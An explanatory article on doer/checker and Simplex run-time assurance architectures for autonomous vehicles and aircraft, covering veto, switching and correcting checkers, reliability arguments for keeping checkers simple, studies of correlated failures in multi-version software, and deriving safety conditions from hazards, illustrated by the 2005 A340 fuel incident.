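# Doer/checker safety architectures for autonomous systems

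## What a doer/checker architecture is

A doer/checker architecture keeps the safety of a robot, vehicle or aircraft from depending on the most complicated part of its control system. One component, the doer, decides what the machine should do next. A much simpler component, the checker, tests whether that would be safe and intervenes if it would not. The doer can be a neural network, a large planning program or even a human pilot. The system's designers do not have to prove that the doer always behaves well, as long as they can prove enough about the checker and the few parts around it.

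The architecture is most appealing when it is infeasible to prove the whole system correct, as with cars that use machine learning to interpret the road. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond et al., 2021), a proposal for such cars, uses the term "trusted base" for the part of a system that its critical safety properties depend on. The system stays safe even if anything outside that base fails. Control engineers call the wider approach run-time assurance, which means keeping a system safe by checking it in operation instead of proving every component correct beforehand. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote et al., 2022), a tutorial led from the US Air Force, lists applications in road vehicles, walking robots, manipulator arms, spacecraft and aircraft.

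### One control cycle

Besides the doer and the checker, the usual design has a fallback, a simple, well-understood controller or manoeuvre that takes over when the checker rejects the doer's command. It also has a switch that selects which command goes through. Sensors supply the measurements, and actuators (motors, brakes, steering) carry out the command.

A hypothetical driverless delivery vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h). Its doer is a learned planner, a neural network that outputs a steering angle and an acceleration. Its checker runs every 0.1 s. The brakes act 0.3 s after a brake command and then slow the vehicle at a rate of at least 4 m/s². At its current speed, the vehicle travels 1 m between checks and 3 m between a brake command and the start of braking.

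A cycle begins when the sensors measure the vehicle's speed and its distance to any obstacle ahead. The planner and the fallback each compute a command from those readings. The fallback's command here is to brake as hard as the vehicle reliably can. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes the same routine for drones, in which both controllers receive the sensor data and compute an output, but normally only the complex controller's output is used.

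The checker then predicts where the vehicle will be if it follows the planner for one more interval, and tests whether the fallback could still keep it safe from there. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains this with a thought experiment in which the complex controller runs for one interval and the safety controller runs from then on. If any state along that path is inadmissible, the complex controller may not run for that interval. Depending on the result, the switch sends either the planner's command or the fallback's to the actuators, and the cycle starts again 0.1 s later.

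In the notation of Hobbs and colleagues, with the current state written $x$, the rule is

$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if } F(x, u_{\text{des}}) \in C_S \\ u_{\text{b}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $u_{\text{des}}$ is the doer's desired command, $u_{\text{b}}$ is the fallback's command and $u_{\text{act}}$ is the command the actuators receive. $F$ is a model that predicts the next state. $C_S$ is a set of safe states that the system never leaves while the fallback is in control.

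The rule keeps the vehicle inside $C_S$ by induction. Suppose the vehicle is inside $C_S$ now. If the planner's command would keep it there, the switch lets the command through. If not, the switch sends the fallback's command, which keeps the vehicle inside because $C_S$ was built to guarantee this. Either way, the vehicle starts the next cycle inside $C_S$, regardless of how good the planner is. The tutorial illustrates this with a car facing a wall and a doer that commands full acceleration towards the wall at every 0.1 s step. The car speeds up as long as it could still stop before the wall, and then the fallback overrides the doer's command.

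$C_S$ must be smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet, because some of those states lead unavoidably to failure. In the same tutorial's example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. A checker that tested only for collisions would accept the car's state until impact.

The induction also requires that the model $F$ be accurate enough, the sensor readings be correct, and the assured parts run on time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* emphasizes that the guarantee holds only if the safety controller and the decision module execute in every control cycle, and that the original Simplex design protected the machine only against faults in the complex controller. A checker cannot protect the machine if it crashes along with the planner's computer.

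Some checkers never look at the doer's command. *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues), an account of an aviation standard by members of the group revising it, describes two permitted variants. The monitor can watch the complex function directly, or watch how the larger system behaves and react when that behaviour passes a threshold. On the delivery vehicle, the second kind of monitor would compare speed with the gap ahead and ignore what the planner had asked for. It would not depend on the planner's internal formats, which helps when the planner changes often. But a bad command reaches the wheels before this monitor can detect its effect, so the threshold has to allow for that delay.

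### Veto, switch or correct

Checkers differ in what they do after rejecting an output. The simplest response is a veto. *Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Wagner and colleagues, 2021), a Carnegie Mellon University patent, places a "safety gate" after each planning component. If the planner's output fails the check, the gate sends nothing on.

A robot arm at rest can safely go without a command, but a vehicle moving at 10 m/s needs one, so a veto on a moving machine always comes with a fallback, even if it is only a default in the brake controller. In the patent, a downstream "priority selector" provides the fallback. It forwards the primary channel's command if one arrives, and otherwise forwards a command from a second, "safing" channel, which has its own gate. If neither channel sends a command, the selector triggers a motion stop, which on a road vehicle means cutting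 the throttle and applying the brakes.

Switching makes the fallback explicit. Simplex, an architecture from the 1990s, made this form standard. A high-performance controller drives while a simple, verified one stands by, and control passes entirely from one to the other. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) writes the output as a weighted sum of the two controllers' commands. In ordinary Simplex, the weights are 1 and 0, and they swap when control switches.

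The jump itself can be a problem for systems such as pacemakers, which the same paper notes are sensitive to very small changes in control actions. Hobbs and colleagues describe "chatter", in which control switches back and forth at the edge of the envelope, wearing out actuators and unsettling passengers. A common remedy is to latch the fallback so that it keeps control until a separate release condition is met. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), where the doers are learned controllers, the decision module returns control to the doer once the system is both safe and stable.

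*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy* instead changes the weights gradually. This is smoother, but the blended command needs its own safety argument, because averaging a swerve to the left with an equal swerve to the right, for example, would steer the vehicle straight ahead toward the obstacle.

The gentlest response is to correct the doer's command by as little as possible. Hobbs and colleagues cover a family of methods for this under the name active set invariance filtering. At each instant the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

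$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u \in U} \lVert u - u_{\text{des}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to the safety constraints on } u$$

The filter picks the command closest to the doer's from those that the actuators can carry out and that keep the system safe. If the doer's command is already safe, the filter doesn't change it.

Suppose the delivery vehicle's planner commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² while a parked van blocks the lane, and any command above −0.5 m/s² would leave too little room to stop. A veto discards the command and leaves the response to downstream components. A switch applies the fallback's full −4 m/s². A correcting filter applies −0.5 m/s², which a passenger would barely notice, and brakes harder in later cycles if the planner keeps commanding acceleration.

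According to Hobbs and colleagues, a filter of this kind is used in the Robotarium, a laboratory where outside users run their own code on a swarm of small robots over the internet. The operators cannot verify every user's program, and they want experiments to stay as close as possible to what the user wrote, so a filter that makes minimal corrections suits them. Such a filter requires more computation and a more complex trusted part than a switching checker with a precomputed envelope. It needs gradients of the safety constraints and a solver that delivers an answer in time, while the switching checker needs little more than a prediction and a comparison.

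### What voting, heartbeats and alarms leave out

Long before checkers, safety engineers used redundancy. The classic method is to run the same software on several computers and take the majority output. This handles a broken computer very well but doesn't catch a software bug, because every copy makes the same mistake at the same time and the vote is unanimous. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, described a second problem, which they called the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old copies outvote the new ones and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

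Giving each computer a differently written program avoids identical bugs. Koopman and colleagues object that every version must then meet the safety-critical standard, which at least doubles the cost, and that perhaps nobody knows how to write even one version of autonomy software that meets it.

A doer and its fallback are redundant in a looser sense, which Sha and colleagues called "analytic redundancy". Both must satisfy the same safety requirements, but they need not produce the same output. Their example is the oxygen mask on an airliner, which supplies the oxygen passengers need in an emergency but is otherwise a poor substitute for a pressurised cabin.

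A heartbeat is a weaker safeguard than a checker. The doer's computer sends a signal at regular intervals, and a supervisor reacts if the signal stops. This detects a program that has frozen or crashed, but not one that issues unsafe commands, because a planner can steer towards a pedestrian and still send every heartbeat on time.

Alarms do carry that information, but someone else has to respond to them. Hobbs and colleagues open their tutorial with an F-16 flight over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up". The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover, but the student was unconscious and heard neither the alarm nor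 the radio calls.

What saved the aircraft was the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which the Air Force had begun fitting less than two years earlier. It predicted the collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The warnings had been correct and timely. The difference was that Auto GCAS had authority over the controls. (That authority has limits: a conscious pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre or turn the system off, and the tutorial reports that the off switch helped pilots to trust it.)

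A checker isn't right for every system. Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance adds cost, testing, components that can fail and more openings for cyberattack. They advise leaving the checker out if a simple controller can do the whole job or if engineers can exhaustively verify the primary controller. They also see run-time assurance as a way to raise confidence in a system whose doer is already reasonably good, not as a justification for flying any system, however poor its doer.

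### From system upgrades to driverless cars

Simplex's developers originally built it so that engineers could safely upgrade feedback control and radar systems without shutting them down. It was meant for industrial and defence users who kept outdated computers because a faulty upgrade could cost too much. Sha and colleagues describe a plant whose research department had found a way to improve yield and quality with a minor change to the control program. The line manager refused because the technician who wrote the code had left, and the last attempt to modify it had stopped the process and cost thousands of dollars. With Simplex, a trusted "safety unit" would stay in place while engineers replaced the rest on the running system. To demonstrate this, the team invited audiences to alter the software that balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod hinged at the bottom that falls over unless a controller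 keeps correcting it. People could insert any bugs they liked into the application, and the team reported that these changes could improve the control but not make it worse.

*The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) sets out the control problems involved and applies the design to a process for depositing thin films in chip manufacture. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) turns the method into a general principle. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008), a dissertation Crenshaw wrote under Sha, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

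Sha's best-known example, the Boeing 777's flight control system, was already in use. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slide summary of the 2001 paper, describes how the system handles hardware faults with three parallel channels, each with three different processors. For software faults, it has two controllers, a new and sophisticated primary one and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Jackson and colleagues explain that the primary controller delivers highly optimised behaviour over a wide range of conditions, while the secondary one ensures that the aircraft stays within the envelope of the earlier, simpler design.

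According to Nagarajan and colleagues, Clark and colleagues at the Air Force Research Laboratory applied the term "run-time assurance" to this framework in 2013 and set out a mathematical basis for computing the safe boundary. In 2015, Schierman and colleagues used checkers at several levels of an aircraft's control system, from the inner control loop to fleet mission planning, with more than one fallback to choose from.

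That work contributed to ASTM F3269, a standard practice for bounding the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft that contain complex functions. ASTM, an international standards body, published it in 2017, with a second edition in 2021. Hobbs and colleagues note that the first edition grew out of Simplex and that the second allowed for filters that correct commands.

Koopman and Wagner introduced the terms "doer" and "checker" to self-driving vehicles in a patent whose first application was filed in January 2016. They describe Simplex as having two doers and one checker. One of the doers is the fallback, which has to be highly reliable because nothing checks it. Their design gives the fallback a gate too, so both planners can be of ordinary quality and only the gates and the selector need rigorous development. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood,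 Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) similarly relaxes Simplex's requirements on the fallback, using run-time checks instead of an advance proof that it is safe.

Each tradition kept its own vocabulary, and the parts correspond roughly as follows.

| Part | Simplex papers | Hobbs and colleagues | ASTM F3269 | Koopman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doer | high-performance, complex or advanced controller | primary controller | complex function | primary unit |
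| Checker | decision module | boundary or safety monitor | safety monitor | safety gate |
| Fallback | high-assurance, safety or baseline controller | backup controller | recovery function | safing unit |
| Switch | part of the decision module | decision logic | RTA switch | priority selector |

Doer/checker and Simplex architectures correspond only loosely in places. Simplex papers usually combine the checker and the switch into one component. The term "baseline controller" is also ambiguous. Mehmood and colleagues use it for the fallback, but Hobbs and colleagues found that other authors use it for the doer.

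### Assurance levels

In all of these schemes, the checker has more evidence behind it than the doer, and industries grade that evidence in assurance levels. An assurance level is the rigour of development and verification that a standard demands of a function, set by how bad a failure of that function would be. Aviation uses letters, with A the strictest. IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety electronics, uses safety integrity levels (SILs), with 4 the strictest. Process Engineering's *SAFE CONTROL of critical systems*, a trade article on a draft of that standard, predicted that hazardous plants rated SIL 1 or above would need an independent safety system beside their ordinary process control, which is the same division of labour in an older industry. The level belongs to the function rather than the component that performs it, so a checker inherits the level of whatever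 it bounds. Nagarajan and colleagues write that if a complex flight function would need level A, the components that bound it need level A as well. On the delivery vehicle, the checker, the fallback and the switch would all have to meet the level that a collision at 10 m/s calls for, while the learned planner could fall short of it. The arrangement is worthwhile only if those parts are simple enough to meet that level.

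## Why the checker must be simpler than the doer

Lui Sha begins his case for simplicity with three observations. Other things being equal, complex programs have more bugs than simple ones. Programmers fix the obvious bugs quickly, but the last few are much harder to find. Every project has a limited budget, so effort that goes into one component is not available for another.

*Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a lecture based on Sha's slides, turns these observations into a formula. The reliability $R$ is the probability that a program runs for a time $t$ without failing:

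$$R = e^{-kCt/E}$$

Here $C$ is the program's complexity, $E$ is the development effort, and $k$ is a constant. The failure rate is $kC/E$, so doubling the complexity doubles it and doubling the effort halves it. Each additional unit of effort reduces the failure rate by less than the one before. Going from 100 to 200 units removes half of the original failure rate, and going from 200 to 300 removes only another sixth of the original rate.

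Complexity in this formula means logical complexity, which Foo defines by the number of cases or states someone has to examine to verify the program. It has little to do with running time, so a slow program can be logically simple.

The formula is a simple model that fits the observations, not a measured law, but Bishop and Bloomfield derived a similar relationship differently in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*. They assume that testers remove each fault the first time it causes a failure. A fault that causes failures at rate $\lambda$ survives a time $t$ with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, so it adds $\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$ to the expected failure rate. This contribution is largest when $\lambda = 1/t$, where it equals $1/(et)$. A program that began with $N$ faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most $N/(et)$. With ten initial faults and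 1,000 hours of use, the bound is about 0.0037 failures per hour. Lowering it to 0.00037 would take 10,000 hours of use, compared with 1,000 hours for a program that began with one fault.

### The sorting example

Sha's standard illustration is sorting a list. In the lecture's version, a student called Joe has to write a sorting program. Joe remembers bubble sort, which is easy to write but slow, and has a 50% chance of getting the faster quicksort right. A correct and fast program earns an A, a correct but slow one earns a B, and an incorrect one earns an F. If Joe submits quicksort alone, an A and an F are equally likely. Joe can instead run quicksort, check the result, and fall back on bubble sort if the check fails. A bug in quicksort then lowers the grade to a B rather than an F.

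Checking that a list is sorted takes much less computation than sorting it. For a million items, the check takes 999,999 comparisons, while quicksort typically needs tens of millions and bubble sort can need about 500 billion.

A correct sort must also preserve every item. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), a blog post about the example, points out that a faulty quicksort could lose or alter items and still return an ordered list. Even an empty list would pass a check for order. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* describes a design that prevents this. The untrusted routine can reach the list only through a small verified component, which lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or change them. The same component checks the order in a single pass, and a timer catches a routine that takes too long. If the routine fails either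 test, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is then correct no matter what the fast routine does, and Sha notes that even a human could replace the fast routine.

A robot's checker usually can't confirm that a command is correct, because nobody can specify the one correct steering angle. Sha therefore has the checker test whether the resulting state is safe, so a poor but safe command can pass.

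### Dividing a fixed budget

The formula can be used to compare designs that take the same total effort. Suppose $kt = 1$ and the project has 100 units of effort. If all of it goes into a single program of complexity 10, the program's reliability is $e^{-0.1} = 0.905$.

If three teams each write a version with a third of the effort, each version has a reliability of $e^{-0.3} = 0.741$. A majority vote gives the right output when at least two of the three versions work. If the versions fail independently, this happens with probability $3R^2 - 2R^3 = 0.833$, which is lower than the reliability of the single program.

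Now suppose the project spends 80 units on the doer and 20 on a checker and fallback whose combined complexity is 1. The doer's reliability is $e^{-0.125} = 0.882$, and that of the checker and fallback is $e^{-0.05} = 0.951$. The system becomes unsafe only if both parts fail. If their failures are independent, that happens with probability 0.118 × 0.049, or about 0.006, so the system's reliability is 0.994. Even if their failures are not independent, the system is safe whenever the checker and fallback work, so its reliability is at least 0.951.

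| Design, with 100 units of effort | If failures are independent | Guaranteed without independence |
|---|---|---|
| One program, C = 10 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| Three versions and a vote, C = 10 each | 0.833 | 0.611 |
| Doer (C = 10, effort 80) with simple checker and fallback (C = 1, effort 20) | 0.994 | 0.951 |
| Doer (C = 10, effort 80) with complex checker and fallback (C = 10, effort 20) | 0.954 | 0.882 |

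A checker as complex as the doer may leave the system worse off than no checker. It takes development effort away from the doer, and unless its failures are independent of the doer's, it can't be relied on to catch them. In this model, the system's guaranteed reliability exceeds that of a single program only if the checker and fallback get more effort per unit of complexity than the single program would. If they get a fifth of the budget, they must be less than a fifth as complex as the doer.

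Under the formula, voting among three independent versions is more reliable than a single version once the budget is large enough, although Foo reports that a single version does better "nearly all the time". With 1,000 units of effort, the single version reaches a reliability of 0.990 and the three versions reach 0.997. Safety-critical projects aim for reliabilities at least that high, so for them the case against voting depends on whether separate versions fail independently.

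The doer/checker figures also assume that the checker covers every hazard the doer can cause. If the checker didn't test for a tenth of the doer's failures, the 0.994 would fall to 0.983, and those failures would make up most of the remaining risk. Foo notes that Sha's comparison assumed a perfect acceptance test and that Sha considered such a test hard to achieve in practice.

### Why complex programs fail together

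John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption directly in the 1980s, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two universities to write the same program without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs.

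Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the expected number of shared failures if the programs were independent.

Many of the mistakes came from the problem itself. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first program also failed on all 37. Knight and Leveson found that about half of the faults involved two or more programs. The programs were short, at most 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience, but the program by the most experienced real-time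 programmer also shared several faults with others. The researchers concluded that multiple versions may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that they are useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Five agent systems produced 48 acceptable programs, written in Python, Rust and Pascal. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle containing three points. Many programs instead computed the circle passing through all three, which can be larger. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' tools.

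Voting still reduced the average number of failures in this experiment, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and most of the improvement came from outvoting it. Voting did little about the shared mistake, because two programs that make it will outvote the third. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on run-time assurance for autonomous systems, redundant learned components are also vulnerable to correlated faults, which is a reason to pair components that work in different ways.

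The underlying reason is that some situations are harder than others. Suppose that 99% of situations are easy and neither of two programs ever fails in them. In the hard 1%, each program fails with probability 0.1, independently of the other. Each program then fails in one situation in 1,000 overall, and multiplying the two rates suggests that both fail in one in a million. The true figure is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times worse. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula for two complex channels A and B:

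$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A^{\text{fail}} \times p_B^{\text{fail}} + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ describe how likely each channel is to fail in each situation. Their covariance is positive when both channels are more likely to fail in the same situations. An assessor would need this covariance, as well as the two failure rates, to calculate the system's reliability. The review *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) concludes that it is hard to assess how strongly the failures of particular versions depend on one another.

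### Multiplying by the chance of imperfection

Littlewood and Rushby found a way around the covariance for systems in which one channel is very simple. The idea grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. The reactor has two protection systems, and either can shut it down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code because, besides performing the basic shutdown function, it tests its own hardware and manages redundant parts to stay almost always available. (*Design for Validation* makes the general point that managing redundant hardware can greatly increase complexity, which makes serious hidden design flaws more likely.) The secondary system is hardwired, does much less, and doesn't depend on software.

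Nobody thought it plausible to claim that the primary system's 100,000 lines of code were free of faults, so the system had to meet a limit on how often it could fail when needed. Littlewood and colleagues report that the limit was originally one failure in 10,000 demands, and that the regulator later accepted one in 1,000. For the secondary system, assessors could consider the claim that its design contained no faults at all. They could not be certain of this, but they could attach a probability to it.

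Littlewood and Rushby call a channel "perfect" if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it operates. A demand is a situation in which the system must act to stay safe. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and $p_B$ the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. The derivation has four steps.

1. On any demand, A either succeeds or fails, and B is either perfect or imperfect, which gives four combinations. The system is safe if A succeeds or if B is perfect, so it can fail only when A fails and B is imperfect:

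$$P(\text{system fails}) = P(\text{system fails} \mid \text{A fails, B imperfect}) \times P(\text{A fails, B imperfect})$$

2. An imperfect B might still work on most demands. The derivation pessimistically assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does, which sets the first factor to 1:

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le P(\text{A fails, B imperfect})$$

3. The remaining probability splits into two factors:

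$$P(\text{A fails, B imperfect}) = P(\text{A fails} \mid \text{B imperfect}) \times P(\text{B imperfect})$$

4. Whether B is perfect is a fixed fact about B, the same on every demand. Learning that B is imperfect therefore gives no information about whether this particular demand is a hard one for A. The first factor is just $p_A$, and so

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

The fourth step would not work if $p_B$ were the probability that B fails on the demand. Learning that B had failed would suggest that the demand was hard, which would make it more likely that A had failed too.

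Littlewood and Rushby extend this reasoning to systems in which a simple monitor checks a complex operating channel. For a doer/checker system, $p_A$ is the probability that the doer acts unsafely, and $p_B$ is the probability that the checker or any assured part it relies on is imperfect. If the doer is unsafe in one situation in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the checker contains any relevant fault, the bound $p_A \times p_B$ is one in 100,000. Assessors have to allow separately for common causes, such as a wrong requirement, that make the doer and the checker fail together.

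The bound is useful only if B is simple. For a large program, the probability of at least one fault is close to 1, and the bound is then no better than $p_A$ alone. Simplicity also improves long-term reliability. A program with a small but constant failure rate will eventually fail, but *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* shows that a program unlikely to contain any defect has a high probability of surviving any further period, however long.

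A proof of correctness is strong evidence of perfection but doesn't guarantee it, because the proof shows only that the program matches its specification, and the specification may be wrong.

### What counts as simple

A checker is simple if engineers can examine everything it might do. It must have few enough internal states for them to check every one. Its code must be short and have a known maximum run time, because a correct verdict is useless if it arrives late. The checker should not learn in operation, since it would no longer be the program the engineers verified. A network trained beforehand does not change, but reviewers still have no manageable list of cases to check. The specification should be short enough for an expert on the hazard to read it and judge whether it is right.

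In his Turing Award lecture, quoted in *Essence of Software*, Tony Hoare set the goal of making a design "so simple that there are obviously no deficiencies". Real safety systems are often larger than that suggests. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2012) compares the software at the Darlington nuclear station in Ontario, where the control system has more than 500,000 lines of code and the shutdown systems have around 30,000 to 40,000. The control system has to adjust the reactor constantly to keep it at maximum power within safe limits. The shutdown systems mostly compare measurements with fixed limits, and a shutdown can't be reversed once it begins, which removes a lot of logic.

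Wassyng and colleagues list other ways to simplify a system, such as dropping features, using fewer inputs, giving operators only a basic interface, and avoiding concurrent tasks. They argue that certifying a system of under 100,000 lines is a very different task from certifying one several times that size, because the number of cases to verify grows exponentially. Better verification tools will raise that threshold, but a smaller program will still be easier to verify.

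A component can also become simple, in Sha's sense, by being thoroughly understood. The 747 control laws that back up the Boeing 777's newer controller had been in use for over 25 years. Sha counts them as simple because they have little "residual complexity", meaning complexity that engineers still have to deal with. A formally verified program that engineers can reuse unchanged has no residual complexity.

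Checkers can often be this small because judging an action tends to be easier than finding one. The delivery vehicle's planner must search many possible paths, predict what other road users will do, and weigh speed against comfort. Its checker takes one proposed command and calculates whether the vehicle could still stop in time. The checker can also make cautious approximations, such as treating every obstacle as larger than it is. This makes it less permissive, meaning that it rejects some safe commands, but keeps the calculation short.

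The checker stays simple only if its designers choose a property that is easy to test. Confirming that a route is clear of known obstacles is simple, but confirming that it is the shortest route can take as much work as finding it.

### Whether the difficulty has only moved

Wassyng and colleagues argue that separating safety from control makes the safety system, which most needs to be right, much simpler, although the two systems together are as complex as before. They propose a principle of "conservation of complexity", according to which no design can make a system simpler than the problem it solves. Dividing a program into modules makes each module simpler but adds interactions between them. They argue that separating safety from control is different because the two parts barely need to interact.

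Some of the difficulty moves into the choice of property. A nuclear plant's shutdown software is simple, but its limits come from complex physical analysis. Wassyng and colleagues describe the correctness of the scientific software behind that analysis as an open research topic. A mistake in the analysis would give even a correctly written checker the wrong limit. *Tools for Simple Yet Very High Consequence Controls* (Armstrong et al., 2017) describes similar controls, whose function is simple but whose requirements about what must always or never happen are complex. Moving the difficulty still helps, because experts can spend months on the analysis before the machine runs, whereas a planner has a fraction of a second to deal with each new situation.

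The objection is harder to answer for perception. A reactor's shutdown system reads temperatures, pressures and flow rates from instruments. A vehicle's checker may need the positions of pedestrians, and if it gets them from the planner's own neural network, that network must be trusted too. The checker's code may still be short, but its effective complexity then exceeds a fifth of the doer's. A checker can avoid this problem if it stops the delivery vehicle for anything a distance sensor detects in its path, but probably not if it has to tell a pedestrian from a plastic bag.

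## Deciding what the checker must guarantee

A checker enforces only the conditions its designers wrote into it. To choose those conditions, the designers first list the ways the machine could cause harm. For each hazard, they state a property that the whole machine must maintain, then turn that property into a condition on quantities the checker can measure. Finally, they record every hazard for which they found no such condition. This list shows where safety still depends on the doer, so it matters even though it produces no code.

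### From an accident to a condition

In *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles*, Bagschik, Nolte and colleagues work through the early steps of a safety analysis for an automated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph. A parked van hides two pedestrians at the crossing, and another car is coming the other way. The accident to prevent is the death of a pedestrian. They identify three hazards related to the car's speed: the car does not react to pedestrians, it approaches too fast, or it fails to stop when pedestrians are present. From these they derive the safety goal "Approach pedestrian crossing with adequate speed". The goal applies to the car as a whole and doesn't specify any component, such as a camera, planner or neural network.

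However, a checker can't compute "adequate". Bagschik and colleagues argue that designers cannot replace the word with one number, because the weather, the distances and other people's intentions vary too much. They propose identifying what an adequate speed depends on and having the car calculate that speed while driving. One possible formula for a checker would require that the car can always stop within the stretch of road its sensors confirm is clear. The designers would have to count the road beside the van as unconfirmed, since someone could step out onto it. The car would then slow down for the van without the checker having to know whether anyone is behind it.

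Tipping over is easier to convert. When the delivery vehicle from the earlier sections drives at speed $v$ around a curve of radius $r$, its sideways acceleration is $v^2/r$. On level ground, a rigid vehicle begins to tip when

$$\frac{v^2}{r} > \frac{g\,w}{2h}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $w$ is the distance between the left and right wheels, and $h$ is the height of the centre of mass. If $w$ is 0.8 m and $h$ is 0.6 m, the limit is about 6.5 m/s². The designers might allow half of that, 3.3 m/s², to leave room for bumps and slopes. At 10 m/s, the checker would then reject any curve tighter than about 31 m in radius. It needs only the speed and the steering angle, both of which ordinary sensors measure. It can't measure $h$, which rises when someone puts a heavy parcel on the top shelf, so the designers have to assume the worst load they permit.

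### Why the doer's requirements are the wrong source

Littlewood and Rushby advise against taking the checker's conditions from the doer's software requirements, although these are conveniently already in writing. Such requirements mostly describe tasks for one component, and critical software usually performs those tasks correctly. When a carefully developed system fails, the mistake is often in the requirements or in the interactions between components. A checker that tested the same requirements would not detect these mistakes.

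One recommendation is to take the conditions the checker must guarantee from the safety case, which is the structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Its claims are about what must remain true of the whole system. A good safety case also includes an argument that the doer keeps those claims true, and the checker is needed only because that argument may be unsound.

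### The A340 fuel emergency

Littlewood and Rushby illustrate this with an Airbus A340-642 that was flying from Hong Kong to London on 8 February 2005 when one engine stopped and another began to fail. The aircraft had plenty of fuel, but it was in the wrong tanks. The details come from the official *Report on the incident to Airbus A340-642, registration G-VATL* (2007) by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB).

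Each of the A340's four engines draws fuel from its own inner wing tank. The aircraft carries more fuel in a centre tank, two outer wing tanks and a trim tank in the tail. Two fuel control computers control the transfer of this fuel into the inner tanks. Each continually rates its own health, and the healthier one acts as master while the other stands by.

At 19:34 UTC, about three hours after takeoff, the master lost the outputs that command the pumps and valves. It also lost both of its data links to the flight warning computers, which alert the pilots. Both fuel computers still calculated correctly which valves should open. The standby computer should have taken over, but earlier faults had probably given it an even lower health rating than the master's. (Part of this account is a reconstruction, because both computers passed their bench tests afterwards.)

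From then on, each engine could use only what was left in its own tank. The table follows the tank for engine 1.

| Time (UTC) | Fuel in tank | What should have happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19:41 | 17,200 kg | Transfer from the centre tank, or a warning that it had failed |
| 01:28 | 4,000 kg | Transfer from the trim tank, or a warning |
| 02:28 | 2,000 kg | Transfer from the outer tank, or a warning |
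| 02:58 | 1,000 kg | Low-fuel warning from the master computer |
| about 03:03 to 03:07 | 840 to 704 kg | Independent low-fuel warning |
| 03:28 | 0 kg | |

(The times for the independent warning are an estimate from the rate at which the tank was emptying.)

The pilots received none of these warnings. They opened the fuel display six times between about 21:00 and 03:02, never for much more than 12 seconds. The total on board was correct, since no fuel had leaked, and their procedures did not require them to compare individual tanks. Engine 1 lost power about 40 seconds after its tank ran dry, and shortly afterwards the aircraft still had nearly 27 tonnes of fuel. Engine 4 began to fail 12 minutes after engine 1, but recovered after the commander opened the valves that let the engines share fuel. The aircraft diverted to Amsterdam and landed on three engines.

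The independent low-level warning came from the fuel data concentrators, which read the probes in the tanks. The flight warning computers were programmed to ignore this signal unless both fuel computers had failed. They detected a failure either from a fuel computer's own fault report or from the loss of its data links. The standby computer's links still worked, so the flight warning computers continued to ignore the backup signal.

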